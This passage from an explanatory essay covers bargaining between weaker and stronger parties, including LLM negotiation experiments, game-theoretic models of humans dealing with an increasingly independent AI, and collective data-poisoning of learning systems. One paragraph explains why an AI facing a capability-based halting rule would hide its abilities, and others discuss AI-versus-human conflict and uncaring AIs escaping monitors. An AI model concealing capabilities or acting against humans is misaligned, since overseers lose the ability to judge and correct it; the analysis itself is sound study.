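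In the version with three colours, groups of Bayesian agents achieved up to 80 percent of the largest possible total gain, compared with 62 percent for groups of GPT-4o agents and 59 percent for groups of people. Groups using Gemini 1.5 Pro, also a language model from 2024, did worse. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, whereas the language models often offered more. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and other players often refused their proposals.

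Qian and colleagues never mixed the three kinds of player, so the figures measure how well each does among its own kind. GPT-4o may lose little by being generous when the other players are just as generous. It could lose a lot against a Bayesian agent, which would accept the generous offers without making any in return.

Models can also ignore advantages they know about. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), four small OpenAI models negotiated the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. In some versions the seller was in no hurry and had plenty of interested buyers, and in others the seller was desperate to sell during a recession. With three of the four models, the median price was the same in both situations. With the fourth, o4-mini, the strong seller got $226,300 and the desperate one got $235,000.

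Each model played both sides, so the study tests unequal positions rather than unequal ability. The instructions described the seller's situation in words but left the price limits unchanged, so the description would not have affected a model that used only the numbers. People in an earlier experiment with the same house typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits. They had no such advantages or handicaps, so it isn't clear that they would have responded to them any better than the models did.

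A moderately stronger model may therefore get much of its advantage from ordinary bargaining technique, such as asking for more at the start and conceding slowly. Gemini-3-Pro's opening claims and Opus's higher price for the ruby both fit this explanation. Neither experiment varied the opening offers separately from the model, though, so other differences between the models could be responsible.

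### Do people concede more or less to machines?

People generally offer less to machines than to other people. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people divide 100 points with either another person or a GPT-based agent. The two players took turns making offers, up to three in total, and neither got anything if all three were rejected. The discount factor was 0.6 for the player who made the first offer and 0.4 for the other.

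If both players cared only about points, the first could demand all 100 in the last stage, which is worth 60 to that player one stage earlier. The second player would therefore counter-offer 60 and keep 40, which is worth 16 to the second player at the start. So the first player would offer 16 immediately and keep 84. Proposers also have an advantage in practice, and Fu and colleagues found it was larger between a person and an AI agent than between two people. People also made more generous offers to other people than to the AI agent.

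When the AI agent's earnings could benefit another participant, people were more willing to accept unfair offers from the agent, and the two sides reached agreement sooner. But people did not offer the agent significantly more. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues studied a simpler game in which one side makes a single offer and the other can only accept or refuse it. They found that people mostly treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to give up money when a person benefited from the algorithm's earnings.

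A machine may do worse at bargaining simply because people know it is a machine. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested this in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, with 2,234 people in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had to divide 12 points, and any two members could agree on a division without the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but all the players were people, and none could see their own label.

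In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18 percent less. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they initially offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labelled as AI made a similar distinction. Being left out of agreements accounted for only 29 percent of the gap in earnings. The rest came from worse terms, and the gap remained even when all three players agreed to the division.

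In half the conditions, players were told that an AI opponent was acting for a person. This did not clearly reduce the gap, which was about 15 pence a round with that description and 16 pence when the AI was described as acting for itself. Someone who uses an AI agent to bargain with people may therefore gain from its skill but get worse offers because it is an AI. Project Deal could not have shown this disadvantage because every trader in it was an AI agent.

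People also concede more to machines in some situations. Fu and colleagues review a study of imagined purchases in which people made smaller adjustments in their counter-offers to an algorithm because they thought its price was more accurate and better informed. The effect was stronger among people from poorer backgrounds. In the extortion experiments, people who knew they were playing a computer eventually gave in to its unfair strategy over 500 rounds, but bargaining experiments are usually much shorter.

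People may also get worse deals when the calculations are difficult. In another study in the same review, people acted as retailers and negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with language models acting as suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of negotiations between people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only formal offers, the models got higher prices and a larger share of the profit.

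## What happens when the stronger party stops needing the weaker

In most of these bargaining experiments, each side needed a deal because it earned nothing without one. In a long relationship, that mutual need may not last. The stronger party may find other suppliers, learn to do the weaker party's work itself, or grow so powerful that a quarrel would do it little harm. The weaker party can often foresee this, and that expectation alone can ruin a relationship that still benefits both.

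### A promise that cannot bind

A party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes this commitment problem between states that have no higher authority to enforce their agreements.

Suppose two parties have 100 units to divide this year and another 900 over the following nine years. Either can start a fight, which destroys a fifth of whatever has not yet been divided and gives the winner the rest. This year each has an even chance of winning, so a fight is worth 0.5 × 800 = 400 units to each. From next year on, one party will be so much stronger that the other would win only 10 percent of the time.

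An even split of everything would give each party 500. But next year the stronger party will have no reason to hand over half of the remaining 900, because a fight would then be worth only 0.1 × 720 = 72 to the weaker party, and an offer of 72 would be enough to keep the peace. Even if the stronger party gives up all of this year's 100 now, the weaker party gets only 172 in total, less than half of the 400 it expects from fighting now. So it fights, and each party expects 400 instead of 500.

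Better bargaining skills wouldn't save the weaker party. Even if it could dictate next year's terms, the stronger party would accept no less than 0.9 × 720 = 648, which leaves 252. Adding this year's 100 still gives less than 400. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the general condition. Bargaining fails if the increase in what the rising party could secure by fighting is larger than the amount that peace would save. In the example, the increase is 648 − 400 = 248, and peace would save 200.

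Neither party has misjudged the other's strength or motives. As Fearon points out, the declining side attacks because it expects a bad peace, not because it expects to be attacked later.

The stronger party also loses, so it may gain by limiting its own growth. Suppose it could give up enough of its new strength that the weaker party's chance of winning fell only to 45 percent. The weaker party could then count on 324 later, and would keep the peace if it also received 76 now. The stronger party would end up with 600 instead of 400.

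A concession can itself shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which the two sides never fight if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. At every step the stronger party demands just enough to leave the weaker one indifferent between giving in and fighting, and the weaker one gives in. They fight only if power shifts suddenly, as it might with the loss of a mountain pass. A party that gradually becomes dispensable may therefore never find it worthwhile to resist.

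### Mohseni's model

Mohseni asks when humans would still be better off than before AI if AI systems came to need them less and less. Humans and the AI, which is the stronger party, divide one unit of resources. Four numbers describe the AI's situation:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ (capability) | What the AI produces towards its own goal from one unit of resources, with human help |
| θ (independence) | The fraction of this productivity that the AI keeps without human help |
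| γ (cost of conflict) | The damage humans can do if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the AI's full output |
| α (alignment) | The weight the AI puts on the human payoff, with 1 − α on its own output |

If humans get a share x of the resources, their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their no-interaction baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, humans reach that baseline when 5x = 1, so they need a share of only 0.2 to be as well off as before.

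Suppose first that the AI doesn't care about humans, so α is 0. Without them, it could use all the resources but would produce only θκ. If it leaves humans a share x in return for their help, it produces κ(1 − x). It therefore gains only if x is below 1 − θ, while humans gain only if x is above 0.2. Both can gain only if θ is below 0.8, provided that the work humans do for the AI doesn't require a share larger than 0.2. When θ is 0.7, any share between 0.2 and 0.3 is better for both than no relationship. When θ is 0.9, the AI would give up at most 0.1, half of what humans need.

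Whether the stronger party still needs the weaker depends on how well it would do with the weaker party's help compared with how well it would do without it. The stronger party's capability counts equally on both sides of that comparison, so it cancels out. An AI that is a thousand times more productive than people still has a reason to pay them if it can't keep its power stations running without them.

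Even when a deal could benefit both sides, however, they may not reach one. Mohseni uses Nash's solution with unequal weights, and as the AI's weight approaches 1, it gives humans only what it must. Suppose humans would lose half of their baseline payoff if bargaining broke down, and could keep working on less than the remaining half. They would then end up with half of what they had before AI, even if the AI could produce nothing without them. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values. Without alignment, a deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 percent of them, but the two sides reached one in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities.

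Humans can also get a share by threatening to do damage. The AI will then give humans a share of up to 1 − θ + γ to avoid a breakdown. If θ is 0.9 and γ is 0.15, humans can get up to 0.25, which is more than they need. But this is deterrence rather than mutual benefit, because the AI would be better off if humans didn't exist. The threat also weakens as the AI becomes more productive. Damage of 15 units is 15 percent of full output when κ is 100, but only 1.5 percent when κ is 1,000.

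### How much the AI would have to care

At full independence, when θ is 1 and humans can do no damage, only the AI's care for them can keep them above their baseline. With a capability of 10, leaving humans a share of 0.2 costs the AI 2 units of its own output and gives humans a payoff of 0.63. The AI will do this willingly only if

α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × 2

so its alignment must be at least 0.76. With a capability of 100, the same share costs the AI 20 units, and the minimum rises to 0.97. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, the requirements are 0.84 and 0.98.

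These alignment values depend on the units we use for payoffs. If we multiplied every human payoff by 10, the same AI with the same behaviour would have an alignment of 0.24 instead of 0.76. A statement such as "an alignment of 0.97 is enough" is therefore meaningless unless the units are specified. For any fixed choice of units, though, the required alignment approaches 1 as κ grows.

Mohseni proves the limit on θ and the minimum for α without relying on any particular bargaining rule. The model doesn't establish whether AI will ever become fully independent. Mohseni assumes that growing capability makes the AI more independent, gives it more bargaining power, and makes conflict more damaging to humans and less damaging to the AI. But θ may never reach 1 if new work for people keeps appearing. The claim that alignment must become nearly perfect also depends on what Mohseni calls the premise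 of insatiable goals, which is that the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI grows without limit compared with its value to humans at their baseline.

### Who has leverage, and when to use it

So far we have treated humans as a single party. If several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, each gets only its disagreement payoff, like the interchangeable suppliers described earlier. This holds however badly the AI needs the input, because another group could undercut any that asked for more. Competition between AIs for human help can raise the human share, but not above 1 − θ, because beyond that point the winning AI would be better off without the help.

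People have leverage over an AI when they control something it can't get elsewhere. Mohseni gives an example in which 5 percent of people control the AI's supply of computing. Even with no alignment, this elite stays above its baseline until θ exceeds 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when θ is only 0.5. The gap comes from Mohseni's assumption that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, which is plausible for people who can easily replace one another. The average outcome for all humans could therefore look good even if most people were worse off than before.

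Fearon's commitment problem gives humans a reason to settle terms early. Suppose humans can stop AI from becoming more capable and independent, but only for now. They will stop it if they expect worse terms later, even when both sides could gain from letting it continue. Mohseni's numerical example covers a range of possible later values for the AI's independence and bargaining power. Humans halt development wastefully in 65 percent of cases if the AI has no alignment, and in 86 percent if its alignment is 0.8. Moderate alignment makes these halts more common because it gives humans a better deal at the start, and so more to lose. The wasteful halts disappear only when alignment reaches about 0.995.

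Humans would have no reason to halt the process if the AI could make a binding promise to give them a share later. While they can still stop the process, the AI has to offer enough to persuade them not to. If they wait to negotiate, the terms will reflect the AI's greater power. But it is hard to find a way to bind an AI that may one day outthink whoever enforces the promise.

Humans also have to know how capable the AI is. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its abilities, as long as it loses little by hiding them and evaluators don't expect many AIs to be that capable. Even an AI that cares about humans has this reason if it values being allowed to continue. A rule based only on capability therefore encourages concealment, and catching an AI hiding its abilities doesn't show whether its goals are harmful.

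### Can exchange last anyway?

Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that exchange can last even if AI becomes better than people at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor means giving up $2,000 to make $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the doctor's work to the human. As AI improves, diverting it from its best use means giving up more value. Smith argues that even vast amounts of computing power wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find more uses for it and would still have to choose among them.

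This explains why the human doctor has work, but not why the pay would be enough to live on. The appointment is worth $200. If the land, food and energy that support the doctor for that hour would earn $300 in a data centre, they would go to the data centre in a market. Comparative advantage ensures only that θ is below 1, while humans in the earlier example need it below 0.8. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise warns that the market wage could be too low to survive on, and *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that the principle doesn't determine how many jobs exist or who gets the gains.

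Smith accepts much of this. The argument requires a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of chips. If anyone could turn extra energy into extra computing power, starving people to run more AI might be profitable. Smith thinks this is unlikely because chips are hard to make and the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. But in a 2026 note on the 2024 essay, Smith supports laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. People's living standards would then depend partly on their political power.

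*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. No court could enforce a general promise of peace, because a breach might leave nobody able to bring a suit. But courts can enforce small deals, such as trading computing power for a cure for a disease. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so the law could punish it for fraud or violence.

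In one game, a party that attacks while the other is willing to trade gets 5,000, and each gets 1,000 if both attack. Each round of trade is worth 3 to each party. After 1,667 rounds, each party has earned more from trade than a successful attack would have brought.

The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein expect that including it would only raise the number of rounds needed, but that holds only if the parties are extremely patient. If a payoff in the next round counts 0.999 times as much as one now, even endless trade is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than 5,000. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, the discount factor would have to be above 0.9994. Even then, attacking remains the best response to an expected attack, so each side must also trust the other to trade.

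The larger problem is that the gain of 3 may not last. If the AI needs humans less each year, the value of all future trade will eventually fall below the value of an attack. Humans who foresee this have the same reason to fight now as the party that expects bad terms later. Salib and Goldstein concede that cooperation would end at the limit of AI power, but they think this limit is far away. To reach it, an AI would have to be able to win a conflict with almost no losses, or have nothing to gain from human work. Whether the AI gains more from trade or attack also depends on which resource it lacks. An AI short of chips could pay people in energy to do work that would otherwise use up computing power, whereas one short of energy would do better to take theirs.

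An AI could also use its earnings from trade to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny it the rights to reproduce, improve itself and keep its affairs private. They would also let it keep its other rights only if it did not build up its ability to harm people. These conditions let a rising party limit its own strength. Mohseni objects that someone must still enforce the rules after humans have lost their leverage. If the enforcer is another AI, humans depend on that AI caring about them.

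### Cheap coexistence and satiable goals

Humans may fare well even if an AI no longer needs them. Mohseni credits Matthew Barnett with the argument that such an AI also has less reason to harm them. Economic growth strengthens this argument, because a tiny fraction of an enormous economy's resources could keep everyone better off than before. In Mohseni's model, if human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, the required alignment stays at about 0.73 however capable the AI becomes, even if the AI has all the bargaining power.

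An AI that cares only about its own output loses a little by leaving humans anything it could use. Mohseni agrees that humans would keep their baseline if the AI took nothing they had. But the AI might take a great deal without hostility, by outbidding people for land and energy. Technology reduces how much land, food and energy each person needs, but only up to a point.

The argument is strongest if the AI's goal can be fully satisfied. Suppose the AI can't use more than 80 percent of the resources. Leaving humans the other 20 percent then doesn't set back its goal, so the slightest care for them is enough for it to do so. Less extreme limits also help. Mohseni repeated the 16,384 calculations for an AI whose goal doesn't become more valuable as its capability grows. None of them required an alignment of 0.9 or more, compared with 42 percent when the goal's value did grow.

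Selection among AIs could undo this advantage. Suppose a caring AI leaves humans 20 percent of its resources, an uncaring one keeps everything, and each kind multiplies in proportion to what it keeps. The uncaring kind spreads unless penalties take at least 20 percent of its resources on average. If monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs and take 30 percent of the resources of those they catch, the average penalty is only 15 percent. Developers can counteract this by retiring uncaring AIs, but only if they can recognize them.

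Humans may want to be able to correct the AI as well as live well. Correction can interfere with even a modest goal, so the AI must care enough to allow it. In the model, the better humans are at using their power to correct the AI, the more aligned the AI must be to accept correction.

### Unequal partners in biology

Biologists have long studied partnerships in which one side has far more control. Work on the Red King effect considers how two species divide the gains from a relationship that still benefits both. Mohseni discusses several cases closer to the subject of this section, in which one partner stopped needing the other.

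Mitochondria, which supply energy inside most complex cells, descend from independent bacteria. Most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus, which gives the host control over the mitochondria. Their survival depends on their usefulness to the host. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to carry out the one mitochondrial function it still needed.

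Domesticated species have survived because people feed them and control their breeding. This shows that a very unequal partnership can last, but not that its terms are good for the weaker partner, which would be humans in a similar arrangement with AI.

Working horses were displaced more suddenly. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. Smith explains that the main problem was that urban land and the time of the horses' keepers had become more valuable in other uses. Food mattered less because it had become cheaper.

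A few striking cases can't show how often such partnerships fail, and horses are an imperfect guide to what would happen to people, because horses couldn't negotiate, pass laws or foresee the tractor. But neither comparative advantage nor a long history of usefulness protected them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people now keep far fewer horses, largely for entertainment.

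## Protections that depend on other parties

A party too weak to protect itself may still keep a fair share if others act with it or for it. People, unlike horses, can form a union, hire a negotiator or go to court. The weaker party then depends on those others, who may have different interests or little power of their own.

### How many people it takes to change what a system learns

A firm whose system learns from millions of people has far more data and computing power than any one of them, and one person's data has almost no effect on what the system learns. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many people would have to coordinate to change what it learns.

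In the model, the firm trains a system to label records, for instance by listing the skills that a CV shows. A fraction α of the people put the same mark in their records, such as an unusual character, and attach the label they want the system to learn. Suppose a fraction ξ of ordinary records would contain the mark anyway, and the system makes the best predictions its data allow. Then

chance that a marked record gets the chosen label ≥ 1 − ξ × (1 − α) / α

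The group supplies a fraction α of all records, all marked, while marked records from everyone else make up at most ξ × (1 − α) of the total. The system picks the more common label, so the group fails only where outsiders' marked records outnumber its own. If 1 percent of people take part and the mark appears in one ordinary record in 10,000, the group succeeds at least 99 percent of the time. If the mark appears in one ordinary record in 200, the guarantee drops to about 50 percent.

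Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 CVs from a platform for freelancers. In some of the 25,000 training CVs, they inserted a rare dash after every 20 words and changed the labels. Altering fewer than 125 CVs this way was enough to control the system's predictions reliably. When they could change only the text, they had to alter about 10 percent of the CVs that already had the target label, or 1 to 5 percent of the whole set. Even then, they couldn't reliably control which skill the system ranked first.

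Longer training made the system easier for users to steer, because it learned their planted pattern of dashes more thoroughly. A more capable learner is therefore not necessarily safer from its users, though a more capable firm may be better at finding and deleting the dashes.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) point out in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* that the group's members take a risk when they alter their data, so they also need to know their chances of success beforehand. They can estimate these chances by pooling their records. The estimates improve with the number of members, so 1 percent of a huge platform's users can plan better than 1 percent of a small platform's users.

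In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied a real campaign in which volunteers made 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia pages, adding information about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as restaurant chains and politicians. Many language models learn from Wikipedia. The researchers gave a small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, extra training on the added passages. Its perplexity on them, roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step, fell from 11.9 to 8.4. In another test, they mixed the passages with an equal number of random Wikipedia extracts. In each of five runs, the ten texts that most improved the model's predictions on animal welfare questions all came from the volunteers.

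This evidence is weaker than it seems. Almost any text about animal welfare would probably have beaten random extracts on those questions, and the volunteers' passages made up half of the training texts in that test but make up only a tiny fraction of a commercial model's training data. Brazilek and colleagues also measured how well the model predicts text, not what a chatbot tells people. Companies have paid staff who edit Wikipedia too.

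All these methods work only while the firm keeps learning from the people concerned. If it can get its data elsewhere, those people lose this leverage, though they may still be able to change what they feed into the finished system. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) reports that a small coordinated group can correct some of a system's errors this way, without retraining it or knowing how it works.

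### Free-riding and divided groups

People who stay out of a campaign often benefit from it anyway. Hardt and colleagues describe the problem with a simple calculation. Suppose taking part costs each member c, a group of size α gives each member a benefit S(α), and outsiders get a fraction γ of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if

S(α) > c / (1 − γ)

If the cost of joining is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, selfish people will join once the benefit passes 0.4. Until then the group needs idealists, or someone who pays the early members, and after that it grows by itself. If outsiders get 90 percent of the benefit, the threshold rises to 2, so when the benefit can't exceed 1, no group is large enough to make joining worthwhile for a selfish person.

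The stronger party can raise the threshold by rewarding people who stay out. Paying each outsider 0.1 would raise it from 0.4 to 0.6. Paying everyone might cost more than giving in, but a firm that can predict who is about to join needs to pay only those people, so better predictions make this cheaper.

In a campaign called #DeclineNow, DoorDash delivery drivers agreed to refuse orders that paid too little. The platform then offered each refused order to other drivers for slightly more. Refusals therefore pushed pay up, but the driver who refused could lose the order to someone else. Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) model the campaign in *Decline Now* and find that collective action becomes less effective as the surplus of drivers grows. A platform can therefore weaken a campaign just by signing up more drivers.

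Groups can also fail without any pressure from the firm. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, 2025) found that the success rate can fall from 100 percent to just under 60 when members carry out the plan inaccurately. A group twice as large as another can do worse if its members' actions are four times as noisy. Rival groups can do even more damage. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) describes cases where a group succeeded almost every time on its own but only about a quarter of the time when a second group was trying to influence the same system. A firm might therefore stop a campaign more effectively by encouraging a second one than by fighting the first.

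A rule that protects individuals can weaken a group. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) studied differential privacy, which limits how much a system can reveal about any one person. During training, the firm caps the influence of each record and adds random noise. Both steps also blur the pattern that a group is trying to plant, so the group needs more members to get the same effect.

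Sometimes the firm has no reason to resist. In the model in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), users give high ratings to content they want the platform to recommend more often. A platform that earns money from engagement profits from these extra ratings, even if users mean them as a protest. Users may get better recommendations this way, but they can't threaten the platform with an action that increases its profits.

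### Electing someone tougher

A group can avoid some of these problems by letting one person act for everyone. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) tested what kind of representative people choose by having 630 students play a game that resembles climate negotiations.

In the version with representatives, 18 students formed six "countries" of three. Each country had €120, and its representative decided how much to pay into a common fund over ten rounds. The target was €360, so a fair contribution was €60 per country. If the fund reached the target, the members of each country divided its remaining money. If it didn't, everyone had a 90 percent chance of losing that money. Each group of 18 played three games. Representatives were picked at random for the first game, and after that each country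 could keep or replace its own.

After the first game, voters tended to re-elect representatives who had paid in less and to remove those who had paid in more. After the second, they favoured candidates who promised to pay less than their share. Selfish representatives mostly stayed selfish when re-elected (34 of 42 cases). The other representatives increasingly made up the difference, covering the whole shortfall in 4 of the 15 groups in the first game and in 10 by the third.

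The generous representatives gave in because refusing would have left their countries' members with much less money. Suppose three representatives pay €48 each and the other three pay €72 each. Members of the first three countries keep €24 each, and members of the other three keep €16. If one of the higher-paying representatives refuses to pay more than €60, the fund ends up €12 short, and that country's members can expect only €2 each. People in the prisoner's dilemma experiments lost much less by refusing extortion, and many refused.

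However, only 5 of the 15 groups with representatives reached the target in the first game, compared with 9 of the 15 groups in which six people played for themselves. Groups with representatives also earned less on average over all three games. If every side sends a tough representative, there may be nobody to make up the shortfall. The countries were also equally strong, so the experiment doesn't show whether a tough representative would help against a much stronger opponent.

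### An agent as capable as the other side

A weaker party might instead hire an agent that matches the other side's ability. Suppose a deal creates a gain of 50, of which the weaker party would get 10 by bargaining for itself and 25 with an equally capable agent. But the client has to bargain over the fee with the agent, which is more capable than the client. If the agent takes 80 percent of the 15 it adds, the client ends up with 13. Most of what the client would have lost to the opponent goes to the agent instead.

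Competition between agents would bring the fee down if clients can tell a good agent from a bad one. The voters in Milinski and colleagues' experiment could do this easily, because they saw every contribution by all six representatives. Participants in Project Deal had more difficulty comparing deals, and those with the weaker agent hardly noticed their disadvantage. A client in that position can't tell whether the agent bargained hard, settled early to save effort, or favoured an opponent who brings it more business.

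An agent is most likely to restore the balance between a client and a more capable opponent if its pay depends on a result the client can check, if the client can switch to another agent, and if the agent doesn't depend on the opponent. Checking gets harder as the gap in capability widens. When a negotiation is too complicated for the client to follow, the client may need a second agent to check the first, and must then trust the second.

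### Contracts and mediators

A contract can protect a party that would lose any contest of skill, as long as someone enforces it. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let learning agents agree on payments that depend on what each does afterwards. They proved that if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts and nothing in the game is hidden, every credible equilibrium maximizes the agents' total reward.

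A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 shows how this works. Suppose the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. These are a player's payoffs under the contract:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Player defects | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. But the contract doesn't have to be fair. If it also required the weaker party to pay 0.9 whenever both cooperate, the weaker party would get 1.1 and the stronger party 2.9. The weaker party would still sign, because it would get only 1 without a contract.

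Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared contracts with other ways of getting language models to cooperate. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played four games in every combination. For contracts, each model proposed one, the models voted, and the players could then accept or reject the winner. A mediator works differently. It plays on behalf of everyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all players know in advance, such as cooperating only if everyone has delegated. In these results, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

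| | Average of six models | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 1.14 |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, the weakest models overall, both gained from every mechanism in the table. Qwen3-30B gained most from contracts, while GPT-4o did slightly better with repeated play. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, so a weak model could benefit from a contract it couldn't have written. Mediators helped the two models less than contracts did, because the models often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that delegating was its best move but chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable".

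Contracts also widened the gap between the best and worst scores, from 0.28 to 0.69. A score above 1 means a model received payments on top of what full cooperation would have given it. Capability doesn't fully explain who received these payments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.56, which Tewolde and colleagues attribute partly to its being too nice. Each combination of players met only three times per game, so individual models' scores are uncertain.

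Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which users switch to whichever models earn more. Average payoffs under contracts and mediators rose to nearly 1. This is encouraging for cooperation but not for the weakest models, whose disappearance contributed to the rise.

In these experiments, the software recorded every move and transferred the points automatically, so nobody could hide a breach or refuse to pay. Outside the laboratory, someone has to detect breaches and be strong enough to punish them, and both cost money. As the capability gap widens, the stronger party finds more ways to do harm that the contract doesn't cover or the enforcer can't detect. A mediator has a similar weakness, because the parties must trust it to follow its published plan.

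### Rules for the stronger party

Regulators could also restrict the stronger party directly, for example by making it disclose what kind of agent people are dealing with. Experiments that varied what people knew about their opponents suggest that this can backfire. In long games, students gave in to extortion more when they knew they were playing a computer. Players with an "AI" label also got worse terms in group bargaining, so a disclosure rule could hurt a weaker party that relies on an AI agent to bargain for it. Telling people how capable the agent is, not just that it is a machine, might be more useful, but only if they can get help or go elsewhere.

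Another possible rule would limit how fast or how far a system may adapt to a person. In experiments where people moved a cursor to shrink a black bar, the machine that reacted quickly let the person lead, so forcing it to react slowly would have made people worse off. A ban on revising its rule between trials would have stopped the machine that steered people to its own ideal, but also the similar machine that found out what people wanted. The regulator would therefore need to know the system's objective, which becomes harder to find out as systems become more capable.

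Limiting how far a system may influence people requires a way to measure influence. *Performative Prediction* (2023) reviews one measure called performative power, the largest average change in people's behaviour or circumstances that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. It includes a calculation for Google and price-comparison sites. An online experiment found that moving the top search result down can divert up to 66 percent of its clicks. Suppose a site gets 80 percent of its search visitors from Google, 70 percent of those visitors arrive while it is one of the top two results, and the effect is a fifth smaller for the second result. If the smaller effect is used for both positions, Google can influence at least 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30 percent, of the site's search traffic.

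In a simple theoretical model, a firm has more performative power if it can treat each person differently, and less if people have good alternatives. If two firms offer interchangeable services, neither has performative power. These results support limits on personalization and a right to leave, but they come from an idealized market, not a trial of either rule.

A right to leave protects someone only to the extent that they have a good alternative. Suppose a platform is worth 50 to a driver and a rival is worth 30. The platform can impose burdens of up to 20 before the driver leaves. If the driver's ratings and customer history don't transfer, the rival may be worth only 10, and the burdens can rise to 40. A rule that lets people take their records with them would bring the limit back to 20, though it would somewhat disadvantage the platform and reduce customers' privacy. But if the platform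 improves and becomes worth 100 to the driver while the rival stays at 30, the platform can impose burdens of up to 70, even though the driver is as free to leave as before.
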